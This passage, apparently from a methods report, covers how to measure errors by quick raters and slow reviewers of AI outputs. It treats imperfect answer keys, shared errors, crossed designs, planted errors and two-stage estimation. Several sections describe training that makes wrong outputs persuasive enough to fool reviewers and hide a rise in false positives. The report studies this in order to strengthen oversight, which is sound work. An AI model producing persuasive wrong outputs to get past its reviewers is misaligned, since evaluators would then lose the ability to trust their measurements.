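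The correction also magnifies chance variation. A one-point change in d moves the answer by 1.25 points when the slow error rate is 10%, and by five points when it is 40%. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that margins of error can grow sharply when the judge is weak.

A slow reviewer may also wrongly accept outputs more often than they wrongly reject them, so the correction formula needs a separate rate for each kind of error. Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues (2021), in *Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard*, compared two such formulas from medicine. They applied both to a study of 261 patients that checked a cell test for precancerous changes against an imperfect biopsy. Before correction, the cell test appeared to detect 65% of cases. One formula raised this estimate to 89%, and the other lowered it to 50%.

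In simulations with independent errors, the formula that gave 89% was more accurate, but it failed when very few of the simulated patients were ill. At a prevalence of 1%, its average estimate of the share of cases detected was over five trillion, when the maximum possible value is one. Neither formula worked when the test and the reference standard clearly tended to make the same errors.

### How a rise in false positives can disappear

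Suppose a model gives 50 right and 50 wrong outputs, both before and after training. Quick raters accept 80% of the right ones each time. Training makes the wrong ones more convincing, so quick raters accept 60% of them, up from 40%.

Before training, the slow reviewer errs on 10% of outputs, independently of the quick raters. Training might leave this unchanged, or it might lead to outputs that fool the slow reviewer too. In the last column of the next table, the slow reviewer accepts 30% of the wrong outputs after training, and the quick raters accept all of those as well.

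| Per 100 outputs | Before training | After, slow reviewer unaffected | After, slow reviewer also fooled |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Wrong outputs that quick raters accept | 20 | 30 | 30 |
| True false positive rate | 40% | 60% | 60% |
| Outputs that the slow reviewer rejects | 50 | 50 | 40 |
| Of those, outputs that quick raters accept | 22 | 31 | 19 |
| Measured false positive rate | 44% | 62% | 47.5% |

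Before training, the slow reviewer rejects 45 wrong outputs and, by mistake, five right ones. Quick raters accept 18 of the wrong outputs and four of the right ones, so the study measures an acceptance rate of 22 out of 50, or 44%, instead of the true 40%. If the slow reviewer's error rate stays the same after training, the study measures a rise of 18 percentage points, close to the true 20.

If training also fools the slow reviewer, the measured rise is only 3.5 points. The slow reviewer now accepts 15 of the 30 wrong outputs that fool the quick raters, so those count as right. Only the other 15 can count as false positives, along with four right outputs that the slow reviewer rejected. If the slow reviewer accepted 35% of the wrong outputs instead of 30%, the measured rate would stay at 44%.

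The other figures would be just as misleading. The quick raters' true error rate rises from 30% to 40%, but their disagreement with the slow reviewer falls from 34% to 28%, so a developer would think they had become more accurate. The slow reviewer also accepts 60 outputs instead of 50, which makes the model seem better even though it has not improved.

Correcting for the slow reviewer's original 10% error rate removes the rest of the rise. The corrected estimate is that quick raters accepted 15 of 37.5 wrong outputs after training, or 40%, the same as the true rate before training. A developer therefore has to remeasure the slow reviewer's error rate on the new model's outputs.

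The rise that Wen and colleagues measured on reading questions can't have shrunk in this way, because the people who set QuALITY's answer key never saw the models' arguments. It could have shrunk if the study had instead relied on slow reviewers who judged those arguments.

Measured false positive rates can also rise when the raters have not changed. Suppose a better model gives only five wrong outputs in 100, and the quick raters and slow reviewer are as accurate as before training, with independent errors. On average, the slow reviewer rejects 4.5 wrong outputs and 9.5 right ones. Quick raters accept 40% of those wrong outputs and 80% of those right ones, so their measured false positive rate is 67%, although the true rate is still 40%. Walter, Macaskill and colleagues (2012), in *Effect of dependent errors in the assessment of diagnostic or screening test*, show that the direction of the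 bias can depend on how common the disease is, even when the two tests tend to make the same mistakes.

### Can more judges replace an answer key?

With three judges, researchers can estimate everyone's error rate without treating any of them as correct. The simplest method assumes that all errors are independent and that each judge errs equally often on right and wrong outputs. If Q is the quick rater, A and B are two slow reviewers, and d(QA) is the rate at which Q and A disagree, then:

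(1 − 2f)² = (1 − 2d(QA)) × (1 − 2d(QB)) / (1 − 2d(AB))

Suppose the quick rater disagrees with each slow reviewer on 34% of outputs, and the slow reviewers disagree with each other on 18%. Then (1 − 2f)² = 0.32 × 0.32 / 0.64 = 0.16, so 1 − 2f = 0.4 and the quick rater's error rate, f, is 30%. The same method gives an error rate of 10% for each slow reviewer.

If the two slow reviewers always make the same mistakes, they never disagree, so the method estimates their error rate as zero and the quick rater's as 34%. If the quick rater also makes all of those mistakes, the quick rater's estimated error rate is 20%, the same as if the study had used one slow reviewer and treated every verdict as correct.

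Latent class models generalize this method. They treat the true status of each output as a hidden variable and estimate the error rates that make the observed verdicts most probable. A well-known example is the model Dawid and Skene proposed in 1979 for medical records. *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) describes it as a workhorse for combining crowd workers' labels, and the model's key assumption is that the workers' errors are independent once the true label is fixed.

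Three judges can produce eight patterns of accepting and rejecting. The shares of these patterns must add up to 100%, so they provide seven separate numbers. The model has seven unknowns, which are two error rates per judge and the share of outputs that are wrong. This leaves no data for checking whether the judges' errors are independent. *Insights into latent class analysis of diagnostic test performance* (2007) concludes that the estimates "clearly have no basis" when the errors aren't independent.

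Ignoring errors that judges share can make a judge who errs independently seem less accurate than it is. In *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models*, Keddie, Baerenbold and colleagues (2023) simulated four similar blood tests that tended to miss the same infected patients, and a bacterial culture that erred independently. A model that assumed all the tests erred independently underestimated how often the culture correctly cleared healthy patients. Its 95% intervals for that figure contained the true value in only 8.3% of the simulations, instead of about 95%. Something similar could happen if four people believed the same persuasive answer and a program correctly rejected it. Even so, Keddie and colleagues found that assuming independence was usually much better than treating one imperfect test as perfect.

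Some latent class models allow for shared errors. For instance, Han, Adıgüzel and Carpenter (2024), in *Hierarchical Bayesian Crowdsourcing with Item Difficulty*, let items differ in difficulty and tested their model on dentists' readings of X-rays and crowd workers' judgments about language. But researchers have to choose how the model relates the errors. Albert and Dodd (2004), in *A Cautionary Note on the Robustness of Latent Class Models*, showed that the wrong choice can bias the estimates, and that with few tests the data may not show which choice is wrong. When Keddie and colleagues reanalysed data on 320 Thai patients, the estimated share of infections that a culture detects was 60%, 67% or 74%, depending on which patients' blood test errors they allowed to be related.

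Knowing the truth about some of the items can greatly improve the estimates. Koukounari, Jamil and colleagues (2021) found this in *Latent Class Analysis*, using simulations of tests for a parasitic disease in which the true status of 20% of patients was known. According to the National Institutes of Health, Albert and Dodd found in later work that even a small share of verified cases makes the results insensitive to the assumed form of dependence. For AI outputs, independently checking a random sample could provide those verified cases.

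### Why two readers of the same text share errors

Differences in difficulty between outputs are enough to make quick and slow errors overlap. Suppose that 20% of outputs contain subtle traps, on which quick raters err 70% of the time and slow reviewers 40%. On the rest, quick raters err 20% of the time and slow reviewers 2.5%. The overall error rates are still 30% and 10%. Even if the errors are independent within each group of outputs, both judges are wrong on 6% of all outputs instead of 3%. The study then reports an error rate of 28%, and correcting for slow errors lowers it to 22.5%.

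Researchers could adjust for difficulty if they could measure it, but asking the judges to rate it may not be enough. In tests of AI judges, *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) found that the judges' difficulty ratings explained less than 15% of the excess variation in errors for four of six models. The judges rated almost every item as easy.

Judges who rely on the same evidence also tend to share errors. Dentistry has a close parallel. *Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis* (Alkhattab and Bokhary, 2026) reviewed 44 studies of software that looks for inflammation around tooth roots, and 33 of them compared the software with people reading the same X-rays. If a lesion isn't visible on the X-ray, the software and the dentist will probably both miss it, even if the dentist can't see the software's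 verdict.

One company's software detected 92.3% of the lesions that people had found on the same X-rays. In another study, it detected only 47.9% of the lesions that specialists had found on separate three-dimensional scans. The studies also differed in size and patients, so the type of reference standard may not explain the whole gap. But errors that a test shares with its reference can by themselves make the test look much more accurate. *A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* gives an invented example in which a test that detects 80% of infections appears to detect 96%, because it tends to miss the same patients as the reference.

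The problem may be worse with persuasive text, because training can favour whatever arguments people accept, whereas X-rays aren't selected to mislead dentists. For example, a genuine quotation taken out of context may convince both the quick rater and the slow reviewer. The slow reviewer will probably catch more of these misleading quotations than the quick rater, but will still miss them more often than obvious mistakes.

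Adding AI judges may not help much either. *JABER* (2026) notes that AI judges can make similar errors when they share training data, prompts or criteria, so ten verdicts may provide much less evidence than ten independent ones would. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) points out that if a developer calibrates an AI judge against slow human labels, the result measures agreement with those humans. An AI judge could therefore score well by copying the humans' mistakes.

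Quick raters are unlikely to share some of the errors made in slow review. A specialist might reject a correct answer because of a technicality that a quick rater would never notice. Wrong acceptances are probably more likely to be shared than wrong rejections, because persuasive text can mislead both quick and slow reviewers, so researchers should consider the two kinds of error separately.

### Reporting a range

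A sensitivity analysis shows how the result changes under different assumptions about shared errors. If k is the share of the slow reviewer's errors that the quick rater also makes, then c = ks and:

f = d + (2k − 1)s

For a measured disagreement of 34%, the quick rater's true error rate would be:

| Slow errors that the quick rater shares | Slow error rate 5% | Slow error rate 10% | Slow error rate 15% |
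|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 29% | 24% | 19% |
| As many as if errors were independent | 32% | 30% | 27% |
| Half | 34% | 34% | 34% |
| All | 39% | 44% | 49% |

If slow reviewers err on 5% to 15% of outputs and nothing is assumed about k, the true error rate lies between 19% and 49%. Researchers can narrow this range if they have reason to think that a quick rater is usually wrong when a slow reviewer is, which Obradović calls a "tendency to wrongly agree". Then k is at least one half, so the true error rate is at least as high as the measured one, and the range becomes 34% to 49%. For a sample of 500 outputs, chance variation would widen this to about 30% to 53%.

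Obradović used the same approach for a rapid COVID-19 test. The test missed 15.4% of the infections that a laboratory PCR test found. But if PCR detects only 90% of infections, 100 positive PCR results imply about 111 infected people. If the rapid test also missed the other 11, it missed 23.9% of all infections. If everyone who tested positive only on the rapid test was infected, the rapid test missed 20%. Both figures are well above 15.4%, so a range can be enough to show that the original number was too low.

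The range is only as accurate as the assumed slow error rate. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) used AI judges to estimate how many labels were wrong in part of an image benchmark. Correcting with the judges' error rates on four other sets of images gave estimates from 42% to 87%, while correcting with error rates measured against human labels gave 48%. Similarly, a slow error rate from all of QuALITY would probably be too low for its hard questions, because mistakes in the answer key tend to be concentrated there.

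Checking some of the outputs the judges agree on can narrow the range further. Suppose the judges agree on 66% of outputs, and an independent check of 200 of these finds that both were wrong on eight. Shared errors then make up about 2.6% of all outputs (4% of 66%). With a slow error rate of 10%, the quick rater's true error rate is about 29%, with a range of about 27% to 34% due to chance variation in the 200 checks.

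If another person does the checking, they may repeat some of the original rater's errors. For one subset of items, *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) had a human annotator recheck every item where at least one of two AI judges disagreed with the benchmark's label, plus a sample of those where both agreed with it. The paper presents the corrected accuracy as a sensitivity analysis, not a new accuracy figure, which is sensible because the annotator could also be wrong.

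Researchers comparing false positive rates before and after training need a range for each stage. In the earlier example, the slow reviewer rejected 40 outputs after training, and quick raters accepted 19 of them. Suppose researchers know that the slow reviewer wrongly rejected five correct outputs, and that quick raters accepted four of those. Suppose also that the slow reviewer accepted m wrong outputs, and that quick raters accepted all of these too. The true false positive rate is then (15 + m) / (35 + m), which is 43% if m is 0 and 60% if m is 15. Since the rate before training was 40%, the researchers should report a rise of 3 to 20 points. They could narrow this range by planting errors in answers written in the trained model's style and counting how many the slow reviewer accepts.

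## How can a study separate time, access, tools and people?

Suppose a developer has 200 answers that an AI system wrote about long reports, one answer per report. The developer's quick raters get three minutes and a 500-word summary of the report. Its slow reviewers get 90 minutes and the full text, which averages 20,000 words and takes 80 minutes to read at 250 words a minute. To separate the effect of the extra time from that of the full text, the developer also needs some judges who get only the extra time or only the full text.

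### Two time limits and two kinds of access

A crossed design pairs every time limit with every kind of access, which makes four conditions here. The developer recruits all judges from one pool and assigns them to answers and conditions at random. Every judge gets the same question (does this answer contain a factual error?), the same hourly wage and the same bonus for a correct verdict. A flat fee per answer would distort the comparison, because it would reward judges who have 90 minutes for leaving after ten. Someone who hasn't seen the AI system's answers should write the summaries, since the system might repeat its own mistakes in them.

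| Comparison of error rates | What it estimates |
|---|---|
| Three minutes: summary or full report | What today's raters would gain from the full report |
| Full report: three or 90 minutes | What longer sessions add once raters have the report |
| Summary: three or 90 minutes | What longer sessions add if raters never get the report |
| 90 minutes: summary or full report | What the report adds for people with time to read it |
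| The gain from time with the report, minus the gain without it | How much the report increases the value of time |

The answer key has to come from a separate slow reviewer or an independent check. If it came from the verdicts in the 90-minute, full-report condition, that condition would have an error rate of zero by definition.

*HumanVQA* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used a crossed design for questions about images. Participants saw each image either for 80 milliseconds or for as long as they liked, and they saw the question either only after the image or both before and after it.

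| Accuracy | Question only after the image | Question before and after |
|---|---:|---:|
| 80 milliseconds | 66.9% | 68.7% |
| No limit | 75.8% | 81.0% |

In a study by Kang and colleagues, unlimited viewing raised accuracy by 8.9 points when people didn't know what to look for and by 12.3 points when they did. Each of the 100 online participants answered 60 questions in each of the four conditions, and the researchers rotated the questions so that every question appeared in every condition. An unusually careful participant therefore raised all four averages, not just one. The developer can also have each judge work in every condition, with different answers each time.

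The software should also enforce the three-minute limit. In *How to activate intuitive and reflective thinking in behavior research?*, Isler and Yilmaz (2022) gave people five short reasoning puzzles under various conditions. Two conditions required a first answer within five seconds, but people met that limit only 24% and 28% of the time.

That experiment also shows why it helps to let some people choose their own pace. People who had to answer within five seconds got about 1.5 of the five puzzles right, and people who had to think for at least ten seconds got about 2.2. But people with no time rule also got about 2.2, so the difference came from hurrying the first group, and making the second group wait didn't improve their scores. So reviewers in the developer's study should be allowed up to 90 minutes but not required to stay that long, unless the developer plans to require it of its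 real reviewers.

The main analysis should compare judges by the time limit the developer gave them, not the time they used, because people spend longer on hard answers. In *The relationship between time to diagnose and diagnostic accuracy*, for example, junior doctors took 115 seconds to reach a correct diagnosis and 129 seconds to reach a wrong one.

### Adding a tool or a specialist

Giving half of the judges in each condition a search box would double the number of conditions to eight. A smaller study could test the search box only among judges who have three minutes and the full report, because it would probably help them most.

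If the same person judges an answer without a tool and then again with it, any improvement could come from the tool or from the second look. In *Diagnostic performance with sensitivity/specificity optimized computer-aided detection to detect common abnormalities*, six radiologists read each chest X-ray unaided and then again with detection software. The researchers did not control for the effect of the second look, which they could have done by having some radiologists reread the X-rays without the software.

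The developer can't assign expertise at random. It can put accountants and general contractors through the same conditions, but the accountants may also be more patient or care less about the bonus. The comparison therefore estimates the effect of hiring from a different pool, and the developer usually has to decide which pool to hire from.

### One judge with checkpoints or several with different limits

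To find out whether 10 or 30 minutes would be enough, the developer could give different judges limits of 3, 10, 30 and 90 minutes. It could also have one judge record a verdict at each of those times while continuing to read. For 60 answers, the first design would take 133 hours of judging and the second would take 90. The second design also lets the developer compare each judge's later verdicts with their own earlier ones, so differences between people aren't mistaken for effects of time.

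The main risk is that reviewers may stick to their first verdict, for example by marking an answer as correct after three minutes and then reading the rest of the report for support. In *Guided Reflection Interventions Show No Effect on Diagnostic Accuracy in Medical Students* (Lambe, Hevey and Kelly, 2018), students wrote down a first diagnosis, listed evidence for and against it, considered alternatives and then gave a final diagnosis. They changed their diagnosis in only 17% of cases, although about half of their first diagnoses were wrong. Thirty of the changes corrected a mistake, and 40 replaced a right diagnosis with a wrong one.

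This doesn't prove that writing down a diagnosis made the students stick to it, because Lambe and colleagues had no group that reflected without recording a first diagnosis. The students also got no new information while they reflected, whereas a reviewer at the 30-minute checkpoint has read thousands more words than at the first checkpoint.

Isler and Yilmaz compared people who gave a hurried answer before a slow one with people who gave only a slow one. People who reconsidered their hurried answer for at least ten seconds got about 2.1 puzzles right, and people who had only the ten-second delay got 2.2. Among people who had to justify their answers in writing, those who had given a hurried answer first got 2.2 right and the others got 2.5. This second gap is at the edge of what chance could produce, but it is a reason for caution because slow reviewers often have to write justifications.

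Checkpoints can also change how people read. Someone who knows they have 90 minutes will probably start on page one, while someone with only three minutes will search for a keyword. The first person's verdict at the three-minute checkpoint is then a poor estimate of what a real quick rater would say.

The developer can test for both problems by having other judges give only one verdict, some at three minutes and some at 90. If the judges with checkpoints do worse at 90 minutes than those without, they probably held on to their early verdicts.

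### What slow review costs

Quick rating of all 200 answers takes 10 hours, and slow review of all of them takes 300. Most developers would therefore review only a sample. If the quick raters are wrong about 30% of answers, the standard error of the measured rate for a sample of n answers is:

√(0.3 × 0.7 / n)

| Slow review of | Hours | Standard error |
|---|---:|---:|
| All 200 answers | 300 | 3.2 points |
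| 60 answers, one reviewer each | 90 | 5.9 points |
| 60 answers, two reviewers each | 180 | 5.9 points |
| 120 answers, one reviewer each | 180 | 4.2 points |

With 60 answers, the 95% interval around a 30% error rate runs from about 18% to 42%. That is enough to show that the quick raters have a serious problem, but not that better instructions reduced their error rate to 25%.

A second reviewer doesn't reduce this standard error, because the number of answers stays the same. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) found that, for a fixed budget, rating more items once gave more stable results than rating half as many twice. That favors reviewing 120 answers once, but the developer would then not learn how often slow reviewers disagree, so it should keep a second reviewer for at least some of the answers.

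The table also assumes that mistakes don't cluster by rater. If six quick raters each judged ten of the 60 answers, one careless rater could noticeably raise the total. Even a correlation of 0.05 between the same rater's mistakes would increase the standard error from 5.9 to 7.1 points. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) likewise found that accounting for raters' habits across items increased the budget needed for a significant result.

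Reviewing the same 60 answers under all four conditions takes 186 hours, and using a separate reviewer for the answer key adds another 90. Nearly half of the 186 hours are spent on the condition that gives people 90 minutes and a 500-word summary. A developer that has already decided to supply the full report can drop that condition. The other three still show what the full report adds at three minutes and what extra time adds once people have the report.

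Sixty answers in each condition are too few to detect small effects. With error rates around 25%, the difference between two conditions has a standard error of about 8 points, and the estimate of how much the report increases the value of time has a standard error of about 11 points. Kang and colleagues could measure the corresponding difference of 3.4 points because they had about 6,000 online judgments in each condition.

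### Why the 60 must be a random draw

Suppose the quick raters approve 134 of the 200 answers and reject 66. The developer might want to review only approved answers, since training will reward those. If 32 of the 134 are wrong, a sample of 60 will contain about 14 wrong answers, and the developer will learn that about 24% of approved answers are wrong.

A study that reviews only approved answers won't show how many wrong answers the raters caught. Suppose the raters approved 32 wrong answers and rejected 66 answers. If 48 of the rejected answers are also wrong, the raters approved 32 of 80 wrong answers, a false positive rate of 40%. If all 66 rejected answers are right, the raters approved all 32 wrong answers, and the rate is 100%. The sample of approved answers would look the same in both cases.

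Medical researchers call this verification bias. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* explains that if only patients with a positive test get the reference standard, the test appears to find a larger share of sick patients than it does. The remedy in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* is to also check a random sample of patients with a negative test, large enough to include some sick patients the test missed.

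The answers can have different chances of selection, as long as the developer knows each chance. For example, it could draw 45 of the 134 approved answers and 15 of the 66 rejected ones. Each approved answer in the sample then counts as about 3.0 answers, and each rejected one as 4.4. If someone picks answers because they look interesting, the developer can't calculate these weights.

### Planted errors

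Slow reviewers also make mistakes, and the developer can measure some of these by planting errors. It could add 20 more answers to the review set, each with a figure changed or a conclusion reversed. Reviewing these at 90 minutes each would add 30 hours. If the slow reviewers accept four of the 20, their estimated miss rate for planted errors is 20%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 6% to 44%.

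For *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and to describe each bug as if they had found it in a review. The contractors also had to check that an AI critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts, though the researchers didn't enforce this strictly. Other contractors then reviewed the code. They had a median of five years' experience with Python, could run the code, and took a median of about 50 minutes per example. Even so, they caught far fewer of the planted bugs than the AI critics did. McAleese and colleagues mainly blame short reviews, followed by gaps in the contractors' knowledge and the difficulty of some bugs.

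Those planted bugs were more severe and harder to spot than the bugs raters had found in ChatGPT's ordinary output. But the ordinary bugs were a biased sample too, because a person had already noticed each one. Neither set represents the natural errors that nobody has noticed, which are the ones the developer most wants to know about.

Planted errors can also be too easy to catch. *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?* (2026) tested automatic checks on an AI system's answers to questions about databases. For eight kinds of planted error, which were exactly the kinds the checks were built to detect, the checks blocked between 70% and 100% of the altered answers. They blocked only 43.7% of the wrong answers the system had produced itself. They also blocked more than a third of the unaltered answers, so the developer should include some answers it knows are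 right and count how many the reviewers reject.

A changed figure is a poor stand-in for several kinds of mistake that AI systems make. An answer may leave out an important exception or combine true statements into a misleading whole. It may also rest on a false belief that the reviewer shares, and the person planting errors can include that kind only if they know the belief is false.

Counting the errors that reviewers find can give very different results from counting the bad answers they catch. *A guide to performing a peer review of randomised controlled trials* describes an experiment in which a journal planted nine major errors in reports of medical trials, and 607 peer reviewers found an average of 2.6. Those few may still have been enough for them to reject most of the papers. If the developer asks only whether an answer contains an error, it should plant one error per answer.

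The reviewers shouldn't know which answers the developer has altered, and the altered answers should be a small share of the total. A mammography study, *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)*, notes that readers who know they are being tested tend to find more cancers and raise more false alarms.

### Reviewing the same answer twice

Repeated blind review measures mistakes on real answers. A second reviewer judges the same answer without seeing the first verdict, and neither knows which answers will get two reviews. In *Development and Evaluation of Machine Learning in Whole-Body Magnetic Resonance Imaging*, for example, the researchers sent 93 of 188 scans, chosen at random, to a second experienced radiologist without telling the readers which ones.

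Suppose the two slow reviewers disagree on 11 of the 60 answers, or 18%. One of them is wrong each time, so their average error rate is at least 9%. If their mistakes are independent, it is about 10%. If they are both wrong on another 5% of answers, it is 14%, but comparing their verdicts would not reveal these shared mistakes. Planted errors can reveal them, because the developer knows the right verdict in advance. Using both a second review and planted errors gives a better estimate of the slow reviewers' error rate, which is needed to correct the quick raters' results.

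A second rater working alone may add little. McAleese and colleagues found that when contractors re-rated answers that someone else had called "flawless", they gave a much lower rating only 6% of the time. When an AI critic had claimed to find a problem and contractors could read its critique, they lowered the rating in 24% of cases. The figures aren't directly comparable, because the critic had picked out the suspicious answers, but they suggest that second raters working without a critique missed some of the same problems as the first.

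Medical studies often have the same person repeat a reading after a few weeks, and *A multicenter study to evaluate the analytical precision by pathologists* also rotated the images to disguise them. A long report is harder to disguise. Someone who spent 90 minutes on it will probably remember it a month later, so the developer should use a different reviewer for most of the repeats.

### Combining 200 quick ratings with 60 slow reviews

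The developer has quick ratings for all 200 answers and slow verdicts for only 60. Two-stage estimation uses both. Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, describes it for studies in which an AI system rates everything and human experts rate a sample, but quick raters can take the AI system's place. To estimate what share of the answers slow reviewers would reject, the developer predicts the slow verdict on every answer from its quick rating, then corrects the predictions with the slow verdicts it has:

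estimate = average prediction for all 200 answers + average of (slow verdict − prediction) for the 60 reviewed answers

Suppose an earlier study found that slow reviewers reject 20% of the answers that quick raters approve and 70% of those that quick raters reject. With 134 approvals and 66 rejections, the average predicted rejection rate is 36.5%. The random 60 include 42 approved and 18 rejected answers, so the developer expects slow reviewers to reject 21 of them, but they reject 24. The predictions were too low by 3 in 60, or 5 percentage points, so the final estimate is 41.5%.

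Kim points out that the method stays valid with poor predictions because the researcher controls which answers get the slow review. This is another reason to draw those answers at random. If the developer predicted 0% for every answer, the formula would return the slow reviewers' rejection rate in the sample, 24 of 60.

Good predictions make the estimate more precise. If N is the number of quick ratings, p the share of answers that also get slow review, and R² the share of the variation in slow verdicts that the predictions explain, the result is as precise as this many slow reviews:

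N / (1 + (1 − R²) × (1 − p) / p)

With 200 quick ratings, 60 slow reviews and an R² of 0.70, the estimate is as precise as one from 118 slow reviews alone. The 10 hours of quick rating would save 87 hours of slow review. But if quick raters approve 32 of 80 wrong answers and reject 18 of 120 right ones, R² is only about 0.22. The estimate is then as precise as one from 71 slow reviews alone, and the quick ratings save about 16 hours of slow review. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* similarly finds that adding LLM ratings works better than using only human labels in some circumstances but not others.

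Kim also works out how many slow human ratings a study needs. If AI ratings predict the human ratings with an R² of 0.70, a study can match the precision of 200 human ratings with 100 human ratings and 400 AI ratings, or with 65 human ratings and 2,000 AI ratings. It needs at least 60 human ratings, however many AI ratings it adds. Having people review more of the kinds of answers that the AI ratings predict badly reduces the number of human ratings needed by at most 12.9% in Kim's examples.

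The method is less useful for estimating the quick raters' own error rate. In the example, 24% of their approvals and 27% of their rejections are wrong, so knowing which verdict a rater gave is almost no help in predicting whether it is a mistake. A second quick rating of each answer might help, because raters probably disagree more often on the answers they get wrong.

Two-stage estimation also treats the slow verdict as correct, as Kim acknowledges. It estimates what slow reviewers would conclude if they had time for all 200 answers, so the estimate includes any mistakes they would make.

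### What to report

Many studies leave out the details that readers need to interpret a comparison. Kang and colleagues checked 101 papers that introduced tests of questions about images. Forty-nine gave a human score, and only one of those stated a time limit. A reporting standard for AI evaluations in chemistry and biology, *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), already asks for the number of people, their qualifications, how the researchers recruited them and what resources they could use. For a comparison of quick and slow verdicts, researchers should also report:

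- The time limit and the time people actually used, including the range. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), raters compared pairs of stories of about 500 words each, and their median times per pair ran from 108 to 418 seconds. At 250 words a minute, reading both stories takes 240 seconds.
- What each group could consult, and which parts they opened.
- The exact question and the pay rule.
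- How the researchers chose the answers for slow review, and each answer's chance of selection.
- Wrong approvals and wrong rejections separately for each condition, with the number of answers behind each rate.
- How many planted errors the slow reviewers missed, and how often two of them disagreed about the same answer.
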